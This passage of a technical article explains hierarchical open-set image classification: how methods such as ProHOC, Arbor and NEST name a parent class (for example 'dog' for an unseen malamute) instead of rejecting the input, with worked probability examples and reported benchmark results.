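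The standard ImageNet results support the claim that near test sets are harder than far ones, but not the size of the gap. A rough correction is to drop SSB-hard and Textures, the two sets with the most known objects, and compare NINCO with iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. In Shin and Kim's results for ResNet-50, this reduces the gap from 9 points to 7 for MSP and from 21 to 11 for ViM. The smaller gaps still partly reflect differences in style, and the sets are still grouped as near or far based on detectors' results.

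## Should a system reject the input or name its parent class?

A malamute is hard to reject because it is a dog, and a classifier trained on huskies and beagles has learned a lot about dogs. A system can use that knowledge by labeling the malamute "dog", which is correct even though the training data contained no malamutes. It would still label a husky "husky", and it would assign an airplane to the root of the class tree, which amounts to rejecting it.

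Naming the parent class works only if the parent has at least two known branches. If husky were the only known dog, "husky" and "dog" would cover the same training pictures, so no classifier could learn the difference. The correct answer for a malamute would then be the next ancestor above "dog".

### Deciding where to stop

In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, Lee and colleagues tried two designs. The top-down design has a small classifier at every parent and starts at the root. At "dog", the classifier chooses among the known breeds, and the search stops there if their probabilities are nearly equal. To encourage this, they also trained each classifier to give equal probabilities for pictures from other branches, such as cats. The design's weakness is that errors add up. If a picture has to pass five decisions and each is right 95% of the time, all five are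 right only about 77% of the time.

The flattened design adds an "other" child under every parent and makes one decision, using a single softmax over all the known leaves and "other" classes. No training pictures exist for "other dog", so Lee and colleagues made some by removing parts of the tree. When husky is removed, photographs of huskies serve as examples of "other dog", and when the whole dog branch is removed, they serve as examples of "other object". The flattened design did better on deep trees, and combining the two designs improved the results further.

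Linderman and colleagues proposed a simpler stopping rule for their hierarchical classifier. The classifier finds the most likely leaf, follows the path from the root towards it, and stops at the last node whose probability is above a threshold set using pictures of known classes. If a photograph gets 95% for dog and 59% for husky, a threshold of 80% gives the answer "dog".

This rule found the correct node for 73% of pictures from unseen classes and 74% of pictures from known ones on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But most of the unseen classes were far from the known ones, so the 73% is weak evidence of how well the rule handles near inputs.

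### How ProHOC chooses a node

*ProHOC* replaces the threshold with a probability for every node in the tree. Wallin and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Train a separate network for each depth of the tree. In the small tree of dogs and cats, one network separates dogs from cats and the other separates the four leaves.
2. Add an "other" child to each parent.
3. For each parent c, take the network one level below it. Let P(c) be the total probability that this network gives to the known children of c, and let H(c) be the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one. The score for "other" is s(c) = H(c) + 1 − P(c).
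4. Divide s(c) and the children's probabilities by their total, s(c) + P(c), so that they add up to one.
5. Multiply the results along each path from the root.
6. Choose the node with the lowest expected tree distance, which is the average number of edges between the answer and the truth under these probabilities.

The score combines two signs of an unseen breed. Entropy is high if the network gives similar probabilities to huskies and beagles, and 1 − P(c) is high if it gives much of its probability to non-dog classes.

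Suppose the leaf network gives a photograph of a malamute 0.50 for husky, 0.30 for beagle, 0.12 for tabby and 0.08 for lynx. The two dog classes total 0.80. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.625 and 0.375, with an entropy of 0.66 (using natural logarithms). The score for "other dog" is this entropy plus the 0.20 given to the non-dog classes, or 0.86. Dividing the three dog scores by their sum, 0.86 + 0.80 = 1.66, gives 0.52 for other dog, 0.30 for husky and 0.18 for beagle.

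If the network one level up gives 95% for dog and 5% for cat, the final probabilities and expected distances are:

| Answer | Probability | Expected tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (other) | 49% | 0.56 |
| Husky | 29% | 0.99 |
| Beagle | 17% | 1.22 |
| Cat (other) | 4% | 2.36 |
| Tabby | <1% | 3.36 |
| Lynx | <1% | 3.36 |

The answer is "dog". Minimising the expected distance is equivalent to going down the tree while one branch holds more than half of the total probability. Here the dog branch holds 95%, but no breed holds more than 29%. The answer would still be "dog" with 40% for husky, 35% for beagle and 25% for other dog, although husky would then be the most likely single answer.

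The separate networks help because a network trained only to tell dogs from cats has to learn what dogs have in common. For unseen aircraft, networks trained at the correct depth named the right group 67.3% of the time, while adding up the leaf network's probabilities gave the right group 50.3% of the time. The advantage was only about 2 to 3 percentage points on the other two data sets.

ProHOC still classifies the malamute as a husky when its logits are 7.5, 4, 1 and 0, which gave husky a probability of 96.9%. The entropy among the dog classes is only 0.13, and almost no probability lies outside them, so ProHOC gives "other dog" 12% and husky 86%.

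### What the extra answers cost

Wallin and colleagues tested ProHOC on SimpleHierImageNet, their rearranged subset of ImageNet, with 518 known classes and 80 unseen ones. They averaged accuracy and tree distance over classes so that classes with many pictures don't dominate. The stopping rule in the table comes from Linderman and colleagues. Accuracy is in percent, and a lower tree distance is better.

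| Method | Accuracy, known | Accuracy, unseen | Distance, known | Distance, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf network alone | 79.7 | 0.0 | 0.82 | 2.12 |
| Stopping rule | 76.8 | 7.8 | 0.77 | 1.78 |
| ProHOC without entropy | 67.8 | 19.2 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| ProHOC | 62.5 | 30.3 | 0.96 | 1.45 |

ProHOC finds the right parent about four times as often as the stopping rule, even though Wallin and colleagues gave the stopping rule an advantage by choosing its thresholds on the test pictures. ProHOC still gets about 70% of unseen inputs wrong, and its accuracy on known classes is 17 points below that of the leaf network.

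Most of the difficulty is in choosing how deep in the class hierarchy to predict. When Wallin and colleagues gave the networks the correct depth, the networks predicted the right parent for 72.5% of inputs from unseen classes. Without the correct depth, their method, ProHOC, often goes one level too deep for an unseen class and stops too early for a known one.

The formula suggests one reason for the early stops. Suppose the leaf network gives "husky" a probability of 90% for a real husky. If beagle is the only other known breed and gets the remaining 10%, husky's probability falls to 68% after normalisation, and ProHOC answers "husky". If the 10% is spread evenly over 117 other breeds, the entropy is much higher, husky's probability falls to just under 50%, and ProHOC answers "dog", although the network gave husky 90% in both cases.

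Whether ProHOC is better than the leaf network depends on how many inputs come from unseen classes. ProHOC is 17.2 points less accurate on known classes and 30.3 points more accurate on unseen ones, so it gives more correct answers overall only if unseen classes make up more than 17.2 / (17.2 + 30.3), or 36%, of the inputs. Measured by tree distance, it does better once they make up more than about 17%. Wallin and colleagues weight known and unseen classes equally in their combined scores, which favours ProHOC more than most uses probably would.

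On iNaturalist19, a collection of wild species, ProHOC found the right parent for 35.6% of unseen classes, compared with 8.4% for the stopping rule, but accuracy on known species fell from 72.4% for the leaf network to 57.7%. On aircraft, it found the right parent for 22.7% of unseen classes and lost only 7 points of accuracy on known ones.

Features from DINOv2 improved ProHOC's accuracy on unseen classes in all three collections, by between 4 and 22 percentage points. On SimpleHierImageNet, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 34.6% on unseen classes and from 62.5% to 81.5% on known ones. On iNaturalist19, it rose from 35.6% to 49.6% on unseen species and from 57.7% to 60.1% on known ones. On aircraft, it rose from 22.7% to 44.8% on unseen classes but fell from 78.0% to 55.6% on known ones. DINOv2's pretraining data included unlabeled pictures of the unseen classes.

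### Inputs from outside the tree

In these tests, every unseen class had a known relative below the root. To also handle distant inputs, Wallin and colleagues add an "other" child to the root and use the entropy of the leaf network as its score.

The aircraft classifier was also tested on three unrelated image collections, including Office31, which contains office objects. ProHOC correctly sent 78.2%, 83.9% and 94.4% of their pictures to the root. Unseen aircraft are thus much harder to place than unrelated objects are to reject, and the gap between near and far inputs remains when a system can name parents.

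Adding the root option lowered the average of known-class and unseen-class accuracy on aircraft from 50.3% to 47.1%. The malamute example shows how this can happen. The leaf probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 have an entropy of 1.16, so the root's "other" child gets 1.16 / (1.16 + 1), or 54%. Because this is more than half, the answer changes from "dog" to the root. The leaf network's entropy rises both when a picture resembles several breeds and when it resembles nothing in the tree.

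### Why tree distance and AUROC can disagree

A binary detector either accepts or rejects a malamute, but a system that names nodes can be right or wrong in more ways. With "dog" as the correct answer, the possible results are:

| Answer for a malamute | Tree distance | As a binary decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | Correct rejection |
| Root | 1 | Correct rejection |
| Husky | 1 | Wrong acceptance |
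| Cat | 2 | Correct rejection |
| Tabby | 3 | Wrong acceptance |

A binary measure gives full credit for labeling a malamute "cat", because a malamute is none of the four known classes. Tree distance treats "husky" and the root as equally good answers, although "husky" is false and the root is only vague. If a poisonous mushroom belongs to the same genus as an edible one, tree distance gives no larger penalty for calling it the edible species than for refusing to name it at all.

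AUROC also differs in that it depends only on how the inputs rank. Suppose a half-hidden husky, a known breed, gets a top leaf probability of 45%, and a malamute, an unseen breed, gets 50%. AUROC counts this pair as an error because the unseen breed scores higher. If the system answers "dog" for both, the malamute's answer is exactly right and the husky's is one edge away in the class tree. Linderman and colleagues prefer tree distance for closely related classes because a vaguer answer is often desirable for an uncertain picture of a known class.

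Their results depend heavily on the choice of measure. With a separate stopping threshold at each node, accuracy on known classes fell from 82.8% to 74.5%, but the average tree distance hardly changed (0.405 before, 0.401 after). The distance stayed about the same because some predictions moved from the correct leaf to its parent, which adds one edge each, while others moved from a wrong leaf to a correct parent, which removes at least one edge each.

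Tree distance also depends on how the tree is drawn. Adding a "working dog" level between husky and dog would add an edge to many errors without changing any picture or probability. Average distances from different trees therefore can't be compared, and a system's rate of false answers is worth reporting alongside them.

### Training with pictures of the unseen classes

Unlabelled photographs collected while a system is in use will usually include some unseen classes. In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin and colleagues train ProHOC's networks on both labelled and unlabelled photographs, using ProHOC's own answers as provisional labels for the unlabelled ones.

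The usual approach is to keep only high-confidence answers, but this didn't work for the parent classes ProHOC named on iNaturalist19. When ProHOC named a leaf, higher confidence meant higher accuracy, but when it named a parent, the two were unrelated. Only 59% of its parent answers were the correct node or an ancestor of it, and raising the confidence threshold wouldn't have filtered out the rest.

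One solution is to add up the probabilities of a node and everything below it, and use that node as the label if the total exceeds 95%. If a picture of a malamute gets 47% for "other dog", 30% for "husky" and 20% for "beagle", no single answer is probable enough, but the total for "dog" is 97%, so the system labels the picture "dog". These totals predicted accuracy well.

As training continued, the networks still became overconfident and began to place unseen classes too deep in the tree. Correct labels for a node tended to appear early and wrong ones later, so Wallin and colleagues stop accepting new labels for a node after the initial burst.

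With 20 labelled pictures per known class on iNaturalist19, this reduced the average tree distance over known and unseen classes from 0.76 to 0.69. Training on every available label but no unlabelled pictures gave 0.71. The gain was smaller on SimpleHierImageNet, where even 50 labels per class gave 1.12, against 1.05 with all the labels. The unlabelled training pictures came from the same unseen classes as the test pictures, so these results don't show how the method would handle a class that first appears after training.

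Coarse labels can help much more. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, consider merged data sets with different levels of detail, where some dogs have a breed label and others, including all the malamutes, are labelled only "dog". Standard training accepts any division of the probability among the known breeds for a picture labelled "dog". Since only the known breeds ever get labels of their own, they end up with all the probability, and the classifier calls a malamute a husky.

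Arbor corrects for how often known breeds have only a coarse label. Let this share be q, and let c be the probability that a picture with given features has only a coarse label. If the picture certainly shows a dog, the probability of "other dog" should be

(c − q) / (1 − q)

or zero if c is smaller than q. With q at 90%, a picture that looks like those with only a coarse label 90% of the time is probably a known breed, and the formula gives 0%. At 97% it gives 70%, and at 100% it gives 100%.

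With 90% coarse labels, Arbor assigned between 76% and 85% of pictures from such classes to the right parent on collections of cars, birds and aircraft. Seven ordinary hierarchical classifiers reached at most 17%. Arbor's accuracy in choosing among the known leaves stayed within 1.6 points of the best alternative. These figures apply only to classes with pictures in the training data, which Mohammad and Younis distinguish from truly unseen ones. The method still has a practical advantage for an operator who can predict the lookalikes, because someone who can't tell a malamute from a husky can still label both as dogs.

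### Building the tree into the features

Another way to use a taxonomy is to arrange the features so that distances between classes match distances in the tree. Ordinary flat space isn't well suited to this, because the number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with depth. Hyperbolic space grows exponentially too. In one common model of it, all points lie inside a ball of radius one, and the distance between x and y is

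d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

For two points at radius 0.9, at right angles to each other as seen from the centre, the path through the centre is 41% longer than the direct path in flat space, but only 13% longer in hyperbolic space. This makes hyperbolic space closer to a tree, where the only route between two leaves passes through their common ancestor.

Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, give each class a fixed point in a hyperbolic space, with leaves near the edge and broader classes nearer the centre. They then train the network to place each picture near its class's point. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes held out, this raised the AUROC on the held-out classes from 77.8% to 82.6%. The average tree distance between an unseen class and the predicted one fell from 3.25 to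 2.32.

The network always outputs a known leaf class, so it never names the parent, but its mistakes are less severe. The benefit for rejection varied. With all 100 classes known, MSP's AUROC rose from 77.1% to 82.4% averaged over the near and far test sets, but only from 77.5% to 78.0% on the near sets alone.

### A chain of yes-or-no questions

A full class tree may be unnecessary if an application has only one branch of interest. In *SeNeDiF-OOD*, Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four detectors for a phone app that recognises four architectural styles. The detectors check in turn whether an upload is an ordinary photograph, shows a building, shows a monument and has a known style. A photograph of a cathedral in an unknown style should fail only the last check, so the system can report a monument of unknown style and keep the picture for later training.

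In a test on 6,354 pictures, 88% of those the chain accepted showed a known style, compared with 41% for the app's original filter. The chain wrongly accepted about 106 pictures instead of 1,326. But it also accepted 76% of the known monuments, down from 90%, so it wrongly rejected about 142 more of them.

The original filter is a weak baseline because it rejects a picture only if the app finds no architectural elements in it. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues also trained the last detector on monuments in other styles, which makes near inputs easier to reject if the training examples resemble the pictures that users upload.

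### Does the ranking of methods hold up?

In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on a harder task, in which the system must first find each object in a crowded scene. Their tree has 80 classes in 12 groups, such as animal, vehicle and furniture. Their own method represents each group as a region in feature space, built from the group's known members. Like Lee and colleagues, they hid known classes during training so that the method would learn how far to widen each region.

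The table shows how often each method named the correct node for the same detected objects, in percent:

| Method | 20 known classes | 60 known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical novelty detection | 56.4 | 33.1 |
| Stopping rule | 64.6 | 45.4 |
| ProHOC | 58.9 | 17.8 |
| NEST | 65.0 | 49.5 |

With 20 known classes, the root, "object", is the correct answer for about half of the unknown objects, so a cautious method does well. With 60, every unknown object belongs to a group with known members. ProHOC still answered "object" for most of them and did far worse than the stopping rule, which it had clearly beaten on SimpleHierImageNet. The leaf network's entropy may again be the cause, since doubt among many known classes pushes the answer towards the root. Zhang and colleagues also had to adapt the older methods to features from an object detector, which may have suited some methods better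 than others.

The best method named the wrong group for half of the objects. Of all the unknown objects, including those the detector missed, it found and correctly named 26.7%.

### When is the parent's name useful?

A parent class is a sensible answer only if its members look alike. On SimpleHierImageNet, ProHOC's answers for unseen songbirds were on average 0.34 edges from the truth, because songbirds share a body shape but differ in colour and pattern. For game equipment, the average was 4.22. Its members have little in common beyond their use, and their pictures often contain people and other clutter. In one of the hardest aircraft cases, a manufacturer's known models are small planes, but the unseen one is a large passenger plane.

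Wallin and colleagues had removed ten classes that did not fit anywhere in the tree, including umbrella and sundial, and reduced the number of parents from 234 to 66. Someone applying the method elsewhere may have to make similar changes. A tree drawn for its appearance may also lack the groups that matter to the user.

Naming the parent class is useful only if it also changes what the system does next. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that encounters a zebra. Even if the system can't identify the species, knowing that the zebra is an animal is useful because an animal, unlike a fallen tree, may move on its own.

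Naming the parent and rejecting the input are compatible, because the answer "dog" also means "none of the known dog breeds". A system can act on the parent's name if one response is safe for every member of the class, and otherwise treat the answer as a rejection. The car can slow down for any slow-moving vehicle, but the mushroom app should not call anything edible unless it has identified the species. Neither policy helps when the system confidently picks the wrong leaf class, such as when it calls the malamute a husky.
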